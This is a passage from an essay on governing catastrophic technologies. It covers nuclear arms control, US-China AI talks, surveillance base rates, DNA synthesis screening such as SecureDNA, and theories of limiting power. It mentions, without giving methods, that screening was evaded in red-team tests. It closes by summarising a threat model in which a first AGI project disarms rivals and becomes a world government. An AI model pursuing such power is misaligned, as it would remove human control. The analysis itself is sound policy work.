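Some governments have also used force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The attack on Syria seems to have ended its project. The attack on Iraq may have backfired. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's research in Iraqi sources suggests that it turned a hesitant nuclear effort into a determined, secret one. The attacks on Iran have made inspection harder. Iran has refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites, according to Outlook India.

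The bargain is also unequal. Brazil, for example, chose to join the treaty and may leave it, but it can't remove the five powers' vetoes or make them disarm. More than 70 countries have joined a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has signed it. Countries that gave up weapons or programmes have not always been safer for it. After Russia, Britain and the United States promised in 1994 to respect its borders, Ukraine returned about 1,900 strategic warheads, which it probably couldn't have launched without Moscow's codes. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Muammar Gaddafi ended Libya's programme in 2003, and Western aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011.

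The low number of nuclear states is evidence that a world without a central government can contain a dangerous technology, but not that it can do so by consent alone. Most countries accepted the rules, but a few powerful ones exempted themselves and enforced the rules on the rest, sometimes violently.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, ended on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections of the other's bases a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Both sides said they were still keeping to the limits, though the required exchanges of data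 had also stopped (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026).

Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump ignored the offer and asked for a new treaty that would include China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. China refuses because the United States and Russia have around 4,000 each, and Russia says that any wider treaty should cover Britain and France. Each demand is reasonable on its own, but together they turn a negotiation between two countries into one between five. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

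The reductions of the past 40 years may already be reversing. The total number of warheads is still falling as countries dismantle old ones, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 9,745 were in military stockpiles in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The number on high alert is 2,100 to 2,200, according to SIPRI's abstract of the chapter. DW, citing SIPRI's researchers, reports that more governments are relying on nuclear weapons for their defence. These governments include Finland and Sweden, which supported disarmament for decades but changed their policies after Russia invaded Ukraine and they joined NATO.

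The NPT is in difficulty too. In May 2026, its members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major reason was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected sites. Negotiators had already removed a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

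The requirement for consensus makes failure likely. With 130 states attending, if each had an independent 1% chance of rejecting the text, there was only a 27% chance that all of them would accept it. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) points out that all three recent conferences stalled on a single regional dispute, and argues that conferences should not focus on such disputes. Avoiding them might produce more agreed documents, but a document that left out Iran, North Korea and Ukraine would omit much of the current danger. The treaty remains in force even when a conference fails to agree on a document.

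On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met together for the first time, in Shenzhen. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that they set no timetable and did not mention reducing their arsenals. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same declaration when they met in 1985. Two years later they signed a treaty to eliminate a whole category of missiles, nearly 2,700 in all, under strict inspection. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

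### Why do nuclear powers keep their weapons?

If leaders agree that nobody can win a nuclear war, it seems odd that they go on preparing for one. Lewis-Jones, who studies nuclear politics at Cardiff University, explains this behaviour with *ontological security*, a term in international relations for a state's need for a stable sense of what kind of state it is. He rejects the usual explanation, that states want to survive, because nuclear deterrence puts their survival at risk.

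On this account, governments and their citizens get their sense of identity partly from routines, including long rivalries. American leaders in the Cold War defined their country against the Soviet Union, and the arms race reinforced that identity every year. Disarmament would disrupt that identity. Lewis-Jones cites NATO's statement that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist, which makes the weapons part of the alliance's identity. He suggests persuading democracies that threatening to kill millions of civilians contradicts their values, and giving every great power a secure and respected place in a new order without nuclear weapons.

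British history gives Lewis-Jones some support. In 1946 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, reportedly said that Britain needed a bomb "with a bloody Union Jack on top of it", because he disliked how an American official had just spoken to him. But concern for survival can explain more than Lewis-Jones allows. A government might think that keeping its weapons carries a 0.5% risk of nuclear war each year, while giving them up alone would carry a 2% risk of attack. It would then keep them to survive, even though a 0.5% annual risk amounts to about a 39% chance of nuclear war over a century. If everybody disarmed and the risk fell to 0.1% a year, the chance over a century would be about 10%. Every government could prefer that world and still be afraid to move first, as in 1946.

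The two explanations call for different remedies. Fear of being cheated calls for better inspection and small, matching reductions. Such reductions cut American and Russian arsenals a great deal without either country losing its sense of national identity. Attachment to the weapons would matter more when a country had to give up its last ones. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has come close to that point, so we can't tell from history how strong the attachment is.

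### First agreements on AI

Governments have only begun to discuss limits on artificial intelligence. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments.

A communication channel between the two governments could help if AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid or water system, because the first country's government would need to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. One investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. The explanation would also help only if the other side had reason to believe it.

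At Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Rediff, 2026). Trump then announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of what they would be or when they would apply (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, KJZZ, 2026). Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had said that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times).

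In the United States, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord in September promising internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

As with uranium and CFCs, the small number of suppliers makes AI easier to control, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But AI has no cheap substitute, and both governments expect it to bring wealth and military power. They also have not agreed to inspections of each other's AI development.

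## Can monitoring find the dangerous few without exposing everyone?

Treaty inspectors look for factories, reactors and missiles. Finding one person with a deadly plan is harder, mainly because such people are so rare.

Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting a catastrophe, in line with Bostrom's guess of about one in a million. A monitoring system judges each person once, catching 99.9% of the plotters and wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. That accuracy would be extraordinary. The system finds 7,992 plotters, misses 8, and flags about 8 million innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

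This is the *base-rate problem*: when the thing you are looking for is rare enough, even an excellent test produces mostly false alarms. If a share *b* of people are plotters, and the test catches a share *s* of them and flags a share *f* of everyone else, then

share of alarms that are real = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The world could cope with 8 million false alarms if they came only once. If each took a police officer a day to clear up, about 36,000 officers could do it in a year. But Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would judge everybody continually. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, it would flag 8 million innocent people every day, and each person would have about a 31% chance of being wrongly flagged within a year. If police jailed everyone the system flagged, they would lock up about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter, ten times the ratio that Bostrom thought a terrified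 public might accept.

A second test helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it were equally good and applied to everyone the first had flagged, it would flag about 8,000 innocent people and 7,984 plotters, so about half the alarms would be real. But if both tests flag people who buy a lot of chemicals, they will flag the same farmers and teachers.

### Watching a narrow point

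A plotter who needs a particular material has to get it from somewhere, so a monitor can check orders for the material instead of people. Suppose one order in 10,000 is dangerous. The table shows the results of applying the same test as before to these orders.

| What the system checks | How much of it is dangerous | How many alarms are real |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
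| Orders for a sensitive material | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 11 |
| Orders that have already failed one such test | 1 in 11 | About 99 in 100, if the second test makes different mistakes |

People who never order the material aren't monitored at all.

The best-developed civilian example is custom-made DNA. Biologists order it online for research, including work on vaccines and cancer treatments, but it can also supply parts of a dangerous virus. Suppliers therefore *screen* orders. Gammack, who works in the industry, calls the process simple in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares the order with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

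Most customers get only a light check. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent standards and finds they agree that suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but ask for proof of a legitimate purpose only when an order contains a sequence of concern.

### The sniffer dog

Monitoring only a narrow point means the authorities watch fewer people. Other proposals would reduce what they learn about each person. In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel compared two ways to find a bomb in a bag. A police officer who opens the bag sees everything in it. If he uses a reliable sniffer dog instead, he learns only whether there is a bomb. The owner can also see that he used a dog and hear whether it barked.

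Software can work the same way. Suppose someone robs three banks, and the police want to know whose phone was near all of them. The police usually collect tens of thousands of records from the phone masts and look for a number that appears on all three lists. Cryptographers have shown how to compare the lists so that the police learn only the numbers that appear on all three. If each mast logs a random 10,000 of a city's million phones, on average only one innocent phone will be on every list.

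Garfinkel also thinks automation could make officials more accountable. Analysts at the US National Security Agency sometimes looked up their partners or exes, often enough for the practice to have a nickname, LoveInt. Software has no personal motive to do this, though its operators might. Courts can also measure software's error rate, which they can hardly do for one officer's hunches. An agency could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to show that it is following the procedure the public approved without publishing details that would help people evade it.

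*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives this approach a general framework. A system has *structured transparency* to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. The secret ballot is an old example, because everyone learns the result but nobody learns how anyone else voted.

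Three problems make it hard to find the dangerous few without exposing everyone. First, facts come bundled together, so a driving licence that shows a barman your age also shows him your name and address. Second, once someone has a copy of your data, you can't control what they do with it. Third, if you appoint an overseer to watch them, the overseer can misuse the data too.

### Checking an order against a secret list

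DNA screening has privacy problems on both sides. A company's order may reveal a trade secret, and a complete list of the most dangerous sequences would be useful to a terrorist. A free system called SecureDNA, which Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) describe in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, compares the two without showing either to the other side:

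1. Biologists break up dangerous sequences into short pieces. Separate computers called key servers help them scramble each piece with a secret key, and the database receives only the scrambled pieces.
2. A supplier that receives an order breaks it up in the same way and disguises each piece with a random number.
3. The key servers apply the secret key to the disguised pieces, without being able to tell what they are.
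4. The supplier removes its own disguise and sends the result, still scrambled by the key, to the database.
5. The database looks for matches with its scrambled list. It reports any it finds and returns a signed, dated record of the check.

An example with small numbers shows how a server can scramble something it can't read. Suppose the piece of DNA is the number 4, the secret key is 3 and the supplier's random number is 5, and each calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The supplier works out 4⁵ and sends the remainder, 12. The key server receives only the 12, raises it to the power of 3 and sends back the remainder, 3. The supplier raises this to the power of 9 and gets 18. The 9 cancels out the supplier's 5 because the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps, and 5 × 9 is one more than a multiple of 11. The remainder for 4³ is also 18, so the supplier now has the original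 piece scrambled by the key alone, which the database can compare with its list. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to work backwards.

The pieces are short, so without the key somebody could scramble every possible piece and see which results were on the list. SecureDNA splits the key between several servers so that, for example, at least three out of five have to cooperate. If each server had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of three or more being compromised at the same time would be about 0.1%. This protection would fail if a government could control three of the servers.

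The table applies the five components of structured transparency to SecureDNA.

| Component | Meaning | In SecureDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the data can't read it | The key servers see only disguised pieces |
| Output privacy | The answer doesn't give away the rest of the data | The supplier learns about matches but doesn't get the list |
| Input verification | The data come from a known source | Each supplier has a certificate |
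| Output verification | Others can check that the work was done properly | The database signs and dates a record |
| Flow governance | The people affected can be sure that nobody will change the rules improperly | Several servers share the key, but one foundation issues the top-level certificates |

The last component is the weakest, and cryptography can't do much to strengthen it. The privacy is also incomplete, because the supplier still has to read the order to make the DNA, and screening reveals the length of each order to the database. In 2024 all the hazards on the list were already public, so keeping the list secret was mainly a precaution for future discoveries.

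### What tests of screening have found

Baum and colleagues ran their system on more than 150,000 pieces of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It flagged 0.91% of the genes and refused another 0.41%, all of which were closely related to something on the list. They estimate that the system would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide.

The developers ran this test themselves, and it mainly measured false alarms. It also shows that ordering a dangerous sequence is weak evidence that the buyer is dangerous, since nearly all the refused genes had presumably gone to legitimate laboratories. If one order in a million came from a plotter, only about one refusal in 4,100 would involve one, a worse ratio than in the first example, where everyone on Earth was monitored.

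The difference is in what happens to innocent people. If the system refuses a scientist's order, she can show that her institution's biosafety officer has approved the work. SecureDNA lets her attach the approval to her order in advance, so that it goes through automatically. Having to show approval is a nuisance, but it is much less frightening than a visit from a police unit.

Suppliers have done worse at catching dangerous orders, falling far short of a 99.9% detection rate. In October 2023, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, who is one of SecureDNA's developers, tested 38 suppliers with the FBI's approval. They ordered lightly disguised parts of a regulated virus, and 36 of the suppliers sent them.

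Some gaps close quickly once researchers find them. In October 2025, a study in *Science* reported that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past the screening software in computer tests. Nobody showed that the designs would have been dangerous, and the software companies sent out fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have since built a tool to close another gap, and it raised no false alarms in their own test data (Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*).

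But screening depends on recognising a threat, and AI may eventually design proteins that don't resemble anything on any list. Baum and colleagues think screening could keep pandemic viruses out of most people's reach for many years, but they expect such designs to weaken it gradually.

### Who has to screen?

Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, voluntarily screened an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis in 2024, but a plotter can still look for a supplier in the other 20%. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, and a company that skips it can win orders that a careful rival delays or refuses. Gammack and others in the industry are therefore asking for regulation, and the heads of several leading AI companies have signed an open letter to Congress asking for it too (The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur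 virologists*).

The United States took a step towards this kind of monitoring on 5 November 2026. Under a new White House policy, anyone with federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers have to verify customers, use screening software that a federal agency has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

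The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but doesn't bind private buyers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). By one estimate, about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding (*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*). Two bills in Congress would require screening across the market. Esvelt welcomed the policy because it would make misuse harder, but Drew Endy of Stanford was unsure whether the responsible agency would get enough money (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

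Rules elsewhere are weaker or unfinished, and no binding rule covers the whole world. The European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue and expects to adopt it in 2027 (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Britain has only voluntary guidance, though its government is considering legislation (The Straits Times, *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*). China has about 34% of the world's suppliers (ChinaTalk, *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*) and no national screening policy, although some of its largest companies belong to the industry group.

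Mehta and Hopkins argue that one country could fill much of the gap. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so if Congress required screening from everyone who sells to them, many foreign suppliers would comply to keep those customers. They think such a law could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. The other half would still be a large gap, for the same reason as the 20%.

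*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this area. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting those goals would still leave many gaps, but screening could be valuable as one layer among several. In the earlier example of eight plots a year, police who stop 99% of them almost certainly miss at least one within a century. If screening first stopped 90% of the plots, and the police stopped 99% of the rest, the chance of a plot succeeding within a century would be about 55%.

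### Watching the authorities

People still have to run all these systems. Nielsen asks whether somebody could design *provably beneficial surveillance*, which would suppress catastrophic risks and guarantee liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, using mathematical proof where it applies and practical safeguards elsewhere. Past surveillance agencies mostly had little outside oversight, rarely shared the work with people who had different motives and faced no real competition. Nielsen finds this encouraging because it means designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements.

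Nielsen raises this as a question but has no design for it. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the NSA seem to have done with far more information than the Stasi had. That may be because customers can leave Apple, and courts and newspapers can challenge all three. But Nielsen thinks surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which would make competition hard to preserve.

The writer David Brin proposed a less technical safeguard in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside the police station. Brin thought cameras were coming anyway, so he argued that people should insist on *reciprocal transparency*, in which citizens can watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them.

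The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in 2008 that equal information doesn't make people equal. A policeman who looks at your identity card can use what he learns to arrest you, but you can't do much with his. This is a good objection where nobody else will act on what citizens see, but a recording can matter a great deal if courts and elections work. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a "medical incident". A teenager had filmed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury convicted the officer of murder the following year.

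Cameras alone may not change much. In Washington, DC, researchers randomly chose which of more than 2,000 police officers would wear body cameras and found no clear effect on complaints or the use of force. But the police controlled the recordings, so the study didn't fully test Brin's idea.

Reciprocal transparency is also hard to combine with a secret list. Sentinel Bio aims to keep plotters from finding out which suppliers might let an order through, but the same secrecy hides failing suppliers from citizens. Independent inspectors could see the results for the public, though citizens would then have to trust the inspectors.

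### After somebody builds it

A system that protects privacy today may stop doing so if its operators change the software or the law. The American DNA policy, for example, is an executive policy, so a later president could weaken or extend it without Congress.

*Function creep*, the gradual spread of a system to new purposes, is especially hard to see when the list of hazards is secret. SecureDNA's design lets scientists add a hazard without the database operator learning what it is. This keeps dangerous knowledge from spreading, but someone could also add a harmless sequence that a government wanted to control. A customer might discover this only when the system refused her DNA order.

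Apple met the same objection in August 2021, when it announced a system to compare photographs being uploaded to its online storage with a scrambled list of known images of child abuse. The method would have hidden innocent photographs from Apple. Critics replied that governments could demand that Apple add other images to the list, such as political ones. Apple said it would refuse, but it postponed the system within weeks and abandoned it in 2022. Customers and campaigners had stopped the system before it launched, which is much easier than removing one that police already rely on, as the British identity cards showed.

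People may also change their behaviour when they think someone is watching, even if nobody punishes them (a *chilling effect*). Jon Penney (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20% after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Reading about al-Qaeda on Wikipedia is legal and usually sensible. Changes in the news may explain some of the fall, but the study suggests that surveillance can discourage people from informing themselves.

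Monitoring a narrow point such as DNA orders should affect the public less, since most people never place one, but it could discourage the scientists who do. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its controls on research with dangerous pathogens. Beatrice Dias and her colleagues (2010) found that research on anthrax and Ebola continued, but that each published paper cost two to five times as much as before. Those controls went well beyond screening orders, and a rapid increase in funding may explain part of the higher cost. Still, if controls slow vaccine research, they also weaken the defence against natural epidemics.

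Some threats have no narrow point where screening would work. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, nobody could usefully screen everyone who buys glass. An AI model that anyone can download is hard to control at the point of sale. Screening commercial DNA orders would not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme, because governments can make their own DNA, and even private plotters may not need to order it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that the American policy leaves other routes to a dangerous pathogen open, and she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness as well.

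## Who would hold the remaining power, and what would check it?

DNA screeners, treaty inspectors and tax collectors all need some power to refuse, search or punish. An order based on consent has to control these enforcers but leave them strong enough to stop a catastrophe.

### Deudney's two dangers

The political theorist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people are secure only if they avoid two extremes, *anarchy* and *hierarchy*. In anarchy, no authority stands over the parties, and any of them may attack the others. In hierarchy, one party commands the rest and may attack them. He calls this view republican security theory and traces it to classical antiquity. As weapons reach further, people have to avoid both extremes over a larger area. A missile can cross an ocean in half an hour, so that area is now the whole Earth.

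Deudney's alternative is *negarchy*, which a review published by the Carnegie Council describes as order that comes mainly from mutual restraints. His example, in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The states had given up the right to fight each other without submitting to a powerful central government. In 1860 the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers for a country of 31 million, and the states kept their own militias. Congress, the president and the courts could also obstruct one another.

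Luis Cabrera, who interviewed Deudney for the World Government Research Network, mentions one way to apply the idea to nuclear weapons. A global agency would hold part of each country's launch codes. No government could then fire its missiles without the agency's consent, and the agency could not fire them itself because it would hold only part of each code.

The main objection is that such a union may not survive a serious quarrel. The American one ended in a civil war that killed roughly 700,000 people, and the federal government came out of it much stronger. Mutual restraint had also protected slavery for over seventy years, since the slave states could block national attempts to end it. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, contrasts Deudney with a "Weberian" school, named after the sociologist Max Weber, which insists that only an authoritative world state can remove the danger of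 nuclear war. A Weberian could point out that if one country secretly built a missile that needed no outside code, the other countries would have to threaten it, as they do now.

In the early years after Hiroshima, most supporters of world political change wanted a world state. Deudney reports in *Nuclear One-Worldisms* that more recent supporters want deep arms control and the abolition of nuclear weapons. Those goals are less frightening, but they apply to governments, so each country's own police would still have to deal with a lone plotter with a pathogen.

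### How many have to agree?

Requiring more people to approve an action prevents abuses, but it also prevents necessary actions. Suppose nine governments share control of something dangerous. Each has an independent 10% chance of supporting an abuse, and a 10% chance of refusing to act when action is necessary.

| Who has to agree | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a necessary action fails |
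|---|---|---|
| One particular government | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of the nine | 61% | 1 in a billion |
| Five of the nine | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Six of the nine | 1 in 16,000 | 0.8% |
| All nine | 1 in a billion | 61% |

Poland once had something close to the arrangement in the last row. From 1652 a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed deputies to do this, and the country became too weak to defend itself. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided all of it among themselves.

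The excellent results in the middle rows depend on the governments deciding independently. If a shared panic leads all nine to support an abuse 5% of the time, no voting rule can bring the risk below 5%. The table also supports using different rules for different decisions. It makes sense to require broad agreement for irreversible actions but let a few members order a pause, because the others can end a mistaken one later.

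### The narrow corridor

Deudney's theory is mostly about relations between states. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask a similar question about a state and its own people. If the state is much stronger than society, it becomes despotic. If it is much weaker, people live with feuds or under oppressive customs that nobody can overrule. Liberty exists in a narrow corridor between the two, where the state is capable and society is organised well enough to control it.

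To stay in the corridor, both sides have to keep getting stronger. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. In ancient Athens, for example, reformers built up the state's institutions but also gave citizens a way to check ambitious politicians. Once a year, citizens could hold a vote to exile somebody for ten years without a trial. They exiled Themistocles this way, after he had led them to victory over the Persian navy.

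The theory explains why freedom is not necessarily safe under a weak government. It also gives a useful test for any new security measure, which is whether the people who have to check the state gain power as fast as the state does. If a state's ability to monitor people grew by 20% a year, while the ability of courts, journalists and voters to monitor the state grew by 5%, the state's advantage would nearly quadruple in a decade.

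But nobody can reliably measure the power of the state or of society, so it is hard to tell where the corridor is until a country has left it. Germany in the 1920s had a capable state, strong unions, large political parties and a lively press. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the collapse of its democracy by saying that competition between state and society had become a fight in which each side tried to destroy the other. That may be right, but if German democracy had survived, they could have used the same strong unions and parties to explain why. Their book describes what a free country needs better than it predicts which countries will stay free.

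### A truce or a consensus

Arrangements like these last longer if people believe in them. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished two kinds of stability in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In a *modus vivendi*, groups keep the peace because none is strong enough to win, and any would break it if it became strong enough. In an *overlapping consensus*, groups disagree about religion or the good life, but each endorses the same basic rules for its own moral reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and a sceptic because he thinks nobody knows which faith is true. Neither would abandon religious freedom just because their own side had become stronger.

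A truce can end once one side is too weak to defend it, as happened in France. In 1598 the Edict of Nantes ended a long religious war by giving Protestants limited freedom of worship, and the king let them keep fortified towns. The royal army captured their main stronghold, La Rochelle, in 1628. Louis XIV cancelled the edict in 1685, when the Protestants could no longer resist.

Nuclear deterrence is a truce in this sense. The ban on germ weapons may be closer to a consensus, although the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. Rawls's distinction is hard to rely on because a truce and a consensus look much the same from outside while power is balanced, and the difference shows only when somebody has an opportunity to cheat. A real consensus can also take generations to form, which may be too slow if a dangerous technology is a decade away.

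Suppose most countries ban kits for making viruses at home, but one peaceful democracy thinks the danger is exaggerated and lets people buy them. Rawls expected agreement only among reasonable views, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he said that free societies need not tolerate aggressive "outlaw states". But this democracy isn't attacking anybody, so the other countries would have to persuade it that the ban follows from something it already believes, such as a duty not to put other people's lives at risk. If they failed, they would have to choose between pressuring it and living with the danger. Rawls rejected a world government, for much the same reasons as Kant.

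### A right to leave

Robert Nozick thought people were too different for any one society to suit them all. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he proposed a *framework for utopia*, in which people form whatever communities they like and are free to leave them. One community might hold all its property in common, another live by strict religious rules, and a third have hardly any rules. Communities that treated people badly would lose members. People would discover good ways of living by trying them, as Mill had hoped, and nobody would have to design the best society in advance.

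A central authority would stop communities from attacking each other and from holding members against their will. Nozick says little about how to restrain that authority, which would need to be stronger than any community. The right to leave may also be of little use to a woman who grew up in a closed sect with no money, schooling or outside friends, and children can hardly use it at all.

The framework also needs at least one rule that nobody can escape by moving. If a thousand communities decided independently whether to ban a world-ending weapon, and each had a 99.9% chance of banning it, there would be a 37% chance that all of them banned it. Leaving a community that allowed the weapon would not protect anyone.

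Nozick's answer, in an earlier chapter, is that people may forbid someone else's risky activity if they compensate him for what he loses. A state might stop a man with epilepsy from driving, but it should then help him pay for taxis. On this principle, the central authority could ban the virus kits and compensate researchers who would then need to use a licensed laboratory. Somebody would still have to decide which risks were large enough to forbid, and a community that disagreed could not opt out.

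### Is world government coming anyway?

Deudney, Rawls and Nozick each look for an arrangement that needs little central power. Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that much more central power is probably coming, and that it would make extinction much less likely.

Jebari and Adler begin with Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century. If the risk stayed the same every century, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84%. They think a *world system of governance* could reduce the risk. By this they mean global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that people see as legitimate, and help countries cooperate. The system could be a world state or a close union of separate states.

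Such a system would reduce several dangers at once. Great powers would have less reason to fight or to rush new weapons into production, and countries could no longer leave climate policy or pandemic supplies to somebody else. It could also help with asteroids. Carl Sagan warned that a system for deflecting them might add to the risk of extinction without international trust.

Jebari and Adler then find support for their prediction in all three main schools of international relations:

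- *Realists* think states mainly seek security. After 1945 some of them concluded that nuclear weapons had made separate states unable to protect their people, and that a world power would have to replace them.
- *Constructivists* think ideas and identity matter as much as security. Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that people and states struggle for recognition as equals, that only a world state can guarantee it, and that one will therefore emerge, perhaps within 200 years.
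- *Liberals* expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce each other until war between countries becomes practically impossible, as it has inside the European Union.

John Mearsheimer, a prominent realist, disagrees. He thinks powerful states use international institutions for their own purposes and will not give up their sovereignty. He also thinks no state can conquer the world, because oceans make distant wars too difficult. Jebari and Adler reply that satellites, drones and cyber attacks have made oceans less of a barrier.

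The schools agree less than this summary suggests. Wendt predicts a single state with a monopoly of force, which Deudney wants to avoid. People may also need a new order to be secure and still not get one before a disaster. Even on Wendt's timetable, two more centuries at Ord's level of risk would leave only a 69% chance of surviving until the world state arrived.

The recent evidence for the liberal version is weak too. Jebari and Adler point out that world trade rose from about 25% of global GDP in 1972 to 63% in 2022. But nearly all of that growth had happened by 2008, when trade reached about 61%. Autocracies now also outnumber democracies.

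Jebari and Adler consider extinction but not tyranny, so they do not weigh the fall in extinction risk against the chance that a world state would become a permanent tyranny. Their definition requires people to *see* the world authority as legitimate, but people may trust a government they can't remove.

### Agencies with one job

A middle way is to give a world body real power over one dangerous thing and none over anything else. The European Coal and Steel Community, which Jebari and Adler mention, is a good regional example. In 1951 six countries, including France and West Germany, agreed to put the two industries armies most depended on, coal and steel, under a common authority. The authority could fine companies, and governments had to obey its decisions. A court could overrule it, a parliamentary assembly could dismiss its leaders by a two-thirds vote, and its treaty ran for only fifty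 years.

The Community shows both ways a limited body can disappoint. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, member governments refused to let the authority impose emergency limits on production, leaving it too weak to handle the first big crisis in its own field. Meanwhile, its members were creating other common institutions, which grew into the European Union. When the treaty expired as planned in 2002, the Union took over the Community's work. The members agreed to this at each stage, so it wasn't a seizure of power, but a treaty's expiry date doesn't guarantee that the powers it grants will end.

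A world agency for dangerous pathogens could use most of this design. It could license laboratories and close any that broke the rules, while a separate court heard appeals and national parliaments controlled its budget. It would not need an army or any authority over what people said about it. Such an agency would suit dangers that depend on a few identifiable materials or machines. If it had to control something as common as glass, as in "easy nukes", its powers could not stay limited for long.

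### One AI project or several?

Advanced AI makes these questions urgent, since whoever controls it might not need anyone else's consent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without intending to. The project would decide whose instructions its AI followed. If the AI rapidly designed much better AI, the project might soon be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from catching up. It could choose to share this power, but nobody could force it to.

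The note calls this speculative. Progress might be slow, or competitors might catch up within months. A private company is also less likely to end up in this position than a government, because its own government could take it over.

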